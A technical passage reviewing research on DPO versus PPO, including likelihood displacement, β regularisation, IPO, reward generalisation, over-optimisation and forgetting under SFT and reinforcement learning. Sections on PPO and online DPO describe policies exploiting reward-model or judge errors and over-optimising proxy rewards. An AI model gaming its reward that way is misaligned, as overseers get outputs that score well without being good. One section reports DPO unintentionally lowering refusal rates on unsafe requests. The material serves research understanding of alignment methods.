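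Here *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>l</sub> are the trained model's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected reply, and *r̂*<sub>w</sub> and *r̂*<sub>l</sub> are the implicit rewards of the same two replies. For each pair, the training program calculates the probability of both replies under the trained model and under the reference policy, and uses these four probabilities to calculate the pair's weight. It then finds the change to the network that most increases log *p*<sub>w</sub> − log *p*<sub>l</sub> and takes a step in that direction, scaled by the weight. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, a step that makes both replies less probable still reduces the loss if the rejected reply's log-probability falls more.

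*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that rare replies get a stronger push, because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. A rejected reply that is already rare may therefore keep getting rarer throughout training, which raises the relative probability of other replies. The push can't grow without limit, because the softmax makes the gradient of the probability shrink along with the probability. But it fades only as DPO gives the pair less weight.

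A toy model shows how DPO can make the chosen reply less likely. Suppose the model answers Yes, No or Never, and its answer depends on one internal number, *h*. The network computes each word's score before the softmax by multiplying *h* by 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, then adding a constant for that word. A labeller has chosen No over Never. Raising *h* lowers No's score less than Never's, but it raises Yes's score. With β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4, the first update raises *h* by 0.1.

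| *h* | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes (never compared) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.790 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.870 | 0.313 |

By the last row, the loss has more than halved and "No" is 59 times as probable as "Never", up from 8 times, but the model now answers "Yes" 87% of the time.

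### Likelihood displacement in real models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed the same thing in language models of one to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers to prompts that ask whether it agrees with a statement. They then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen reply and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

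| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

The size of the fall in the chosen reply's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama-3-8B lost almost all its probability of answering "Yes" in the third row, but the notable gains went to versions of "Yes" with different capitalization or a space in front. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to replies much worse than the chosen one. Catastrophic displacement happened mainly when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

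Their explanation starts with how a language model scores words. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of that vector with a fixed-length vector for the word. A DPO update on a one-word pair moves the hidden embedding along the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two vectors are alike, most of what they share cancels out. What remains may have little to do with the chosen word and may point towards its opposite, as it does towards Yes in the toy model.

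For longer replies, the hidden embeddings along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H*<sub>w</sub> and *H*<sub>l</sub> are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and the rejected reply, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each. The higher the subset's score, the further the probability of the chosen replies fell, without exception, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall, although earlier work had proposed it as the cause. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected reply was often longer than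 the chosen one.

The most worrying result is that using DPO to encourage refusals can reduce them. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two replies each to unsafe requests, marked refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO on those pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of prompts both replies were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal over another. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead, so most of the damage came from the choice of pairs. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that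 displacement may do more harm in mathematics, because few replies to a problem are correct.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen reply. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, this term kept the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering the pairs did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a DPO loss with such a term and finds little decline in the probability of chosen replies. It has no run without the term, so it can't show how much displacement the term prevented.

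### The two roles of β

In PPO, β scales the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The penalty applies to every sampled reply, so it discourages drift wherever the model has drifted to. In the last row of the toy example, Yes is 8.7 times as probable as under the reference policy. With β = 0.5, the penalty would subtract 1.08 units of reward from each sampled Yes and add 0.92 to each sampled No. PPO would therefore move the model back towards No unless the reward model scored Yes about two units higher.

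DPO's loss contains only the two stored replies in each pair, so it does not directly penalize changes to any other reply. In DPO, β sets how far the margin between the two replies' log ratios must grow before the pair loses its influence, which is very far when β is low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as the balance between ordering the replies correctly and limiting the KL divergence. That description is accurate at the optimum that DPO and PPO share, but during training on a limited set of pairs, a high β restrains the margin on those pairs and restrains everything else only indirectly.

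Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) formalize this point in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They change the objective so that the KL penalty covers only the replies in the preference data. Repeating the DPO derivation from this altered objective gives the same DPO loss, so an experimenter can't tell from a low loss which of the two problems the model has solved. They also prove that if some reply outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every solution of the altered problem gives each reply in the data at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model.

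The two solutions can be far apart, as in the earlier three-reply example with labels only for replies 1 and 2. With β = 1, the full penalty gives the optimum (0.433, 0.096, 0.471), while the partial penalty gives (0.068, 0.015, 0.917). Both have the same DPO loss. This doesn't show that DPO runs end up at the second solution, since the starting point and the network also limit where training can go, but DPO has no term that would correct a run moving toward it.

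PPO's penalty is a noisy estimate from a batch of samples, and like the DPO loss, it is computed only on the training prompts.

### Pairs with one fixed label

Most preference datasets label each pair only once. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes the KL regularisation in DPO ineffective. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin between the preferred and rejected responses gets, and β affects how fast the margin grows but doesn't limit it.

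A reward model fitted to the same labels has this problem too, but its training ends before PPO begins, usually after one pass over the data. The score difference is then fixed and finite, so the KL penalty can balance it. DPO fits the labels by changing the policy itself, so overfitting them moves the policy further from its reference.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, where *m* is the margin, the chosen reply's log ratio minus the rejected reply's:

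$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, and IPO pulls the margin back on any pair that has passed it. DPO would still give a pair at that margin a weight of 0.38. IPO also has a different solution from DPO and PPO. If labellers split 73.1% to 26.9%, IPO settles at a margin of 2.3, whereas DPO and PPO share an optimum of 10. They differ because IPO maximises a different quantity, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes as the probability that the model's reply beats one from a chosen comparison source, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed one, so the KL divergence of the exact solution can't exceed 1/β.

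A finite margin still doesn't determine which replies gain probability. IPO's loss contains the same two stored replies as DPO's, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their experiments with IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO lowered scores on common-sense and mathematics tests unrelated to the preference data.

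### How the two kinds of reward judge new replies

Both DPO and PPO generalize from preference pairs to replies outside them, and may do so incorrectly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets. They then measured how often each model ranked the preferred reply higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

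On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments, or about half. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Since new datasets change both prompts and replies, Lin, Seto and colleagues also tested each change separately. The explicit model did better both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the prompts stayed similar but a different model wrote the replies.

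The second of these tests is the most relevant to PPO, because PPO's reward model has to score replies that change throughout training. The explicit model's accuracy also fell on new data, so PPO still gets some wrong scores, though somewhat fewer than the implicit reward would give. Some of the gap may come from the training settings, since the reward models were trained for one pass over the data and DPO for two, at a low β of 0.03. But errors in the implicit reward affect the policy sooner. The implicit reward is the log ratio itself, so when DPO overrates an unseen reply, the reply has already become too probable. An explicit reward model's error doesn't affect the policy until the policy samples the reply.

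### Why sampling can help when theory predicts no gain

Comparisons have often found that training with a reward model and fresh samples works better than offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a puzzle. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling replies from the model doesn't add any.

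One explanation is that judging a reply is often easier than writing one. A reader can notice that a summary contradicts the original post without being able to write a good summary. If the reward function that explains the preference labels is simple, a network can learn it from fewer pairs than it would need to learn the complicated policy that earns a high reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches the whole space of policies directly, and nothing steers it towards the ones that are optimal for a simple reward.

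This account is compatible with the proof that the two methods have the same solution when their policy and reward classes match. Both have the same set of best fits, but with limited data and training they reach different ones. The account would also explain why explicit rewards generalise better to new replies, although Lin, Seto and colleagues didn't test this.

To isolate the effect of sampling, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in both the offline and the online runs. The reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same data. They report evidence that none of three other explanations fully accounts for the gap: better regularisation towards the reference policy, a computational benefit of on-policy samples, and a wider range of data for the reward model. Regularisation may still account for part of it,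 since Song and colleagues found that adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO helped. Swamy and colleagues claim only that the simple-reward hypothesis has the least evidence against it. Their controlled runs don't include PPO, so they don't test what clipping or a value model contributes.

### Where PPO departs from its objective

PPO repeatedly samples replies and reinforces those with the highest scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, PPO is more likely to reinforce it, and the policy then produces more such replies to reinforce. Xu and colleagues name factual errors and overly complex answers as typical results. The KL penalty limits this only when β is large relative to the reward model's errors. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an error of 0.1 in the score difference between two replies multiplies their relative odds by *e*⁵, or about 148, at the exact optimum.

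Optimising a policy too hard against a proxy reward model can lower its true score, an effect known as over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect without collecting large numbers of human labels, by using a fixed reward model in place of human labellers. Gao et al. trained a proxy reward model on the fixed model's labels, then optimised a policy against the proxy while tracking the fixed model's score. That score followed a differently shaped curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several replies without training the policy. In both cases, the curve's coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The result of a comparison that trains PPO against a small reward model therefore depends on that reward model as well as on the algorithm.

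The value model adds a second source of error. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that this model has to divide the credit for a reply's single score among the tokens. Suppose it predicts a final reward of 1 before a certain word and 0.6 after it, although the word made no difference. The false drop lowers the word's estimated advantage. PPO code usually blends these predictions with the actual final reward, which corrects part of the error, but the rest still makes a harmless word less likely. Xu and colleagues found that large batches and normalised advantages were among the changes that mattered most for PPO's results, and both make the updates less sensitive to noisy estimates. DPO avoids these errors but assigns credit more crudely, since it pushes up the probability of each token in a chosen reply, given the text before it, even if the token is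 a mistake.

PPO can also collapse onto a narrow range of replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists this among the known problems of RLHF. The KL penalty only weakly discourages it, because the penalty is averaged over replies the model still produces and leaves out those it no longer produces. Suppose a model drops replies that held half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of each remaining reply. Its KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, so with β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.014 units of reward. The lost replies are hard to recover because PPO can't reinforce a reply that no longer appears in its batches.

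### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found consistent over-optimisation across a range of KL budgets. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set size. IPO also has a finite target for the margin, so endless growth of the margin under fixed labels can't be the only cause. Wrong extrapolation to replies outside the data would affect all three methods.

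Pipano and colleagues saw the effect within a single training run. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over summaries of Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with those of the original model. Their method, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of a reply's current probability to its reference probability, so the restraint grows as a chosen reply becomes less probable.

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
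|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After four passes, the DPO model lost about two in three comparisons with the model it started from. Of the chosen replies that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became even less probable in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. This drop in probability accompanied the loss of quality, but the experiment doesn't prove that one caused the other. The runs also used a β of 0.01, which restrains DPO very little, and the model had barely improved after the first pass. A higher β might have delayed the decline.

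### DPO on freshly sampled pairs

Online DPO replaces the stored preference pairs with new ones during training. The current model writes two or more replies to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO update uses that pair. The judge can be a person, a language model or a reward model. Some versions generate new pairs for every batch, while iterative DPO generates them once per round. Its pairs are therefore on-policy only at the start of a round and become more off-policy as the model changes.

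Fresh pairs partly correct displacement. In the toy example, the first update raised the probability of Yes to 12%. Two fresh samples would then include one No and one Yes about 19% of the time. If the judge preferred No, this pair would supply the comparison that the original data lacked, and training on it would push *h* back down. Fresh pairs also help β limit drift. A reply that has become much more probable than under the reference policy has a high implicit reward, and if the labels don't support that reward, training lowers the reply's probability.

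New samples bring this benefit only if they also get new judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a variant of SPIN, a method that always treats an example from the SFT data as the chosen reply and the model's latest sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its expected update is the same as that of SFT on the examples. The sampled replies contribute nothing on average, because the probabilities of a model's replies can't all rise or fall at once.

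The quality of the judge matters too. Lin, Seto and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B with ordinary DPO, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO. The win rate reached 13.9% with an explicit reward model as judge, but only 11.1% with the model's own implicit reward. They tested only one small model, and most of the gain came in the first of the two rounds. Using an explicit judge also brings back PPO's main weakness, because the policy can exploit the judge's errors.

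Online DPO still differs from PPO in several other ways. The judge's label usually records only which reply is better, so score gaps of 0.1 and 3 produce the same label, while PPO's advantages preserve the size of the gap. Drawing the labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model would restore this information on average, because the higher-scoring reply would win 52.5% of the time with a gap of 0.1 and 95.3% with a gap of 3. Online DPO also has no value model and no separate KL penalty. Similar replies can still cause displacement, as in the refusal experiment, where the model itself had written both replies just before training. And if each round uses the latest model as its reference policy, β limits the drift within a round but not the total.

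## Whether training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting

PPO trains on replies the model has just written (on-policy data), while standard DPO trains on stored replies. Since 2025, several groups have argued that on-policy data explains why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities. If so, PPO should cause less forgetting than offline DPO for the same alignment gain. However, most of their experiments compare reinforcement learning with SFT rather than DPO, and they use tasks whose answers a program can check rather than human preferences.

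### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, using the same prompts. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only those with the correct result.

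They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval (instruction following), WinoGrande (common sense) and HumanEval (programming). Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO. To approximate each method's trade-off between learning and forgetting, they fitted a curve to the models within two accuracy points of the best trade-off.

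As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. They fell most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in old ability. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so they built a toy task. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. When shown an even digit, the network could answer with any even digit and be marked correct. They then measured how much worse it had become at recognising clothing.

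The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model π<sub>0</sub> and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, so it averages over the starting model's replies. In the toy task, a quadratic function of this divergence fit forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and GRPO fell on the same curve. The order used in RLHF gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of change in the weights reached at most 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activations 0.55. For the language models, the R² was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

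If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting distribution rather than on the algorithm, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the model close to that distribution. In the toy task, such labels can be calculated exactly. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues found the distribution over correct answers closest to the starting model's and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Training on offline data can therefore protect old abilities as well as training on the model's own outputs, provided it leads to the same distribution.

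The choice of labels can affect how far SFT moves a model. Suppose the starting model gives three answers with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and only the first two are correct. The closest policy that is always correct is (0.8, 0.2, 0), which drops the third answer and doubles the probabilities of the other two. Its KL divergence from the starting model, in the direction used in RLHF, is 0.69. If a teacher always writes the second answer, SFT leads to (0, 1, 0), which is also always correct but has a divergence of 2.30, more than three times as large.

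*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in larger models. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same model family as Qwen3-32B.

### Why on-policy updates stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which depends on a reward of 0 or 1.

1. The current model samples answers, and the wrong ones get no reward. The correct ones that remain follow the current model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers.
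2. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the current model. In the example, it is (0.8, 0.2, 0).
3. The policy-gradient update moves the model towards this distribution, as far as the network can represent it.
4. Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy that is closest to the starting model.

The proof of the last step assumes that the policies form an exponential family, which has a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore present the proof as an explanation of a tendency and don't claim that real training reaches the closest policy. They also acknowledge that nobody has explained why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

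### Negative examples without on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might affect forgetting. It samples from the current model, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry task with four methods.

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
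| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. Its trade-off resembled GRPO's, while SimPO's resembled SFT's. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two on-policy methods, also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a much smaller KL divergence. The difference therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples.

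This is the part of *RL's Razor* that comes nearest to comparing DPO with PPO, because simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is a relative of DPO. It also learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, but it has no reference policy. Shenfeld and colleagues used this form of its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)\big]$$

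Standard SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the reply and multiplies it by a coefficient.

Because SimPO has no reference policy, it gives the most weight to the pairs that require the largest change from the model's original behavior. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen reply starts 20 below that of the rejected one. SimPO gives this pair almost full weight, and the weight falls to one half only when the chosen reply is 1 ahead, after a shift of 21. DPO starts the same pair at a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.11 after the same shift with β = 0.1.

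The data would have made this worse, because the correct answers came from the SFT data and the wrong ones from an outside model. Preference datasets, by contrast, often include replies from the model that DPO starts from. The result shows that adding negative examples to offline data isn't enough to prevent forgetting, but not that DPO, which has a reference policy, forgets as much as SFT.

### Retaining by Doing

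In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop on the other two tasks as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop elsewhere for the two larger models, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

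| Model | New task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
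| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward, without GRPO's advantage estimate. It caused little forgetting, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate isn't what protects old abilities. REINFORCE usually improved the target task less than GRPO did, which by itself would reduce forgetting, but with Qwen on Countdown it gained more than SFT and still lost nothing on the old tasks.

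They also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and the trade-off stayed about the same except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. That left on-policy data as the main explanation, so they tested how recently the data has to be sampled. SFT on the model's own correct answers, all sampled before training, still caused severe forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This suggests that generating new preference pairs for DPO once per round might bring much of the benefit of sampling at every step.

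#### The argument from two bell curves

Chen and colleagues explain the result through the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises forward KL, the divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one, which heavily penalises missing any reply that the ideal policy gives. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, the divergence from the trained policy to the ideal one, which penalises giving replies that the ideal policy rarely gives. One would expect forward KL to cause less forgetting, because it spreads probability widely, while reverse KL concentrates it.

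A simulation of this used an ideal policy made up of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly less under forward KL. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new curve, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, one of them already on the old knowledge, it forgot less under reverse KL. Reverse KL moved the other curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL stretched the other curve and then took probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap.

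The simulation is weak evidence about training, although a language model surely has more than one mode. With forward KL, the simulated model forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new task at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL. Chen and colleagues did not try any rate in between. With reverse KL, the model also began to forget when they moved the new task further away.

Forgetting also depends on what the training target contains. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, while SFT uses only new data. If a share λ of the SFT data is old samples instead, the SFT optimum keeps exactly that share of the old behaviour.

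The argument is also hard to apply to DPO, because DPO's loss compares two stored replies rather than minimizing forward KL. Its exact optimum is the same policy that PPO approaches by minimizing reverse KL.

### Selective updates as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on seven tasks in a row, using either SFT or GRPO. With SFT, final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best level, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score with reasoning prompts fell from 47.5 to 30.6 after SFT and rose to 48.3 after GRPO.

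Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to its selective updates. If all sampled answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the prompt doesn't change the model. SFT pushes the model towards the example answer even if it has already mastered the prompt or can't yet answer it. Lai and colleagues describe this explanation as empirically motivated, not formally proven, and their filtering experiment doesn't support it strongly. When they removed prompts that the model never answered correctly and then trained with GRPO, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

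The other two studies rule out part of this explanation. REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce update the model on prompts it always answers correctly, and it still forgets little. But because wrong answers get a reward of 0, these methods make no update when every sampled answer is wrong. So neither study rules out that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it skips prompts the model can't answer correctly.

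Lai and colleagues' results also give more reason than the other studies to doubt that on-policy data is enough to prevent forgetting. ReMax, another on-policy method, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning prompts. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed the average accuracy on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and needed restarts. With reasoning prompts, the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, fell from 86.6 to 74.2 without the penalty but rose to 88.5 with it. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, which may explain some of the gap.

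### Learning rate as the cause

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the learning rate affects forgetting more than whether the model wrote its own training replies. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of prior abilities. In a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point and reduced the drop on old tasks by 9.3 points.

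Joshi and colleagues also compared tuned SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. In SDFT, the model generates an answer and is trained to match the token probabilities of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself that is also given the example answer. They looked for the largest gain from each method with at most 3 points of forgetting.

| New task | SFT gain | SDFT gain |
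|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam questions | 7.3 | 18.5 |

On-policy training still had a clear advantage on the bar exam, and it tolerated a wider range of learning rates. *RL's Razor* had already compared many settings, so it is less open to criticism for poor tuning than *Retaining by Doing*. But Joshi and colleagues' chemistry results directly conflict with it. *RL's Razor* reported that SFT reached high accuracy on this task only with substantial forgetting, using Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues got a gain of 34.6 points on the 7-billion model with 1.4 points of forgetting.

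Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the effect of sampling more cleanly. They trained small student models to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher, and changed only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text made a modest difference, and in a finer sweep of learning rates, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

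This result contradicts the claim that on-policy sampling alone protects old abilities, but it is compatible with *RL's Razor*. The teacher sets one target for both kinds of training, so neither can reach a solution closer to the starting model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks, many policies were equally correct, so the methods could end up at different ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a conflicting distillation result, in which SFT on a self-teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than on-policy self-distillation.

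### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in their own models. With Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO on Countdown caused no forgetting at a divergence of 70.6, while SFT on IFEval lost 26.2 points at a lower divergence of 61.1. Within a single task, GRPO always had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But on MMLU, SFT on the model's own answers caused more forgetting than SFT on the larger model's answers, despite a lower divergence.

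*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) helps explain such exceptions. It proves that the KL divergence on an old task bounds the loss on that task. Keeping the divergence low on new prompts limits forgetting only if the old prompts are similar enough to the new ones. This fits InstructGPT, where even a very strong KL penalty didn't fully prevent forgetting.

Other counter-examples from 2026 are weaker:

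- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found two models with nearly identical drift that retained 83% and 95% of their old abilities, but in a small experiment and with a measure other than KL divergence.
- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after SFT despite a larger KL divergence. They used one model, started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one.

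Some later theory, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes the KL rule, so it adds no independent evidence for it. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs that share a starting model and a training task, but it can't replace direct tests of old abilities.

### From SFT and GRPO to DPO and PPO

The theoretical argument in *RL's Razor* does not apply to a learned reward model. The argument relies on many policies having the same top reward, so that training can settle on the one closest to the reference policy. A reward model gives nearly every reply a different score. In the earlier three-reply example, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (1, 0, 2), only the policy that always gives reply 3 has the highest average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.61. With β = 1, the optimum that DPO and PPO share has a divergence of only 0.23. With human preferences,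 a run that continues to convergence therefore depends on the KL penalty to stay close to the reference policy, although the penalty could usually be removed in the studies with checkable rewards.

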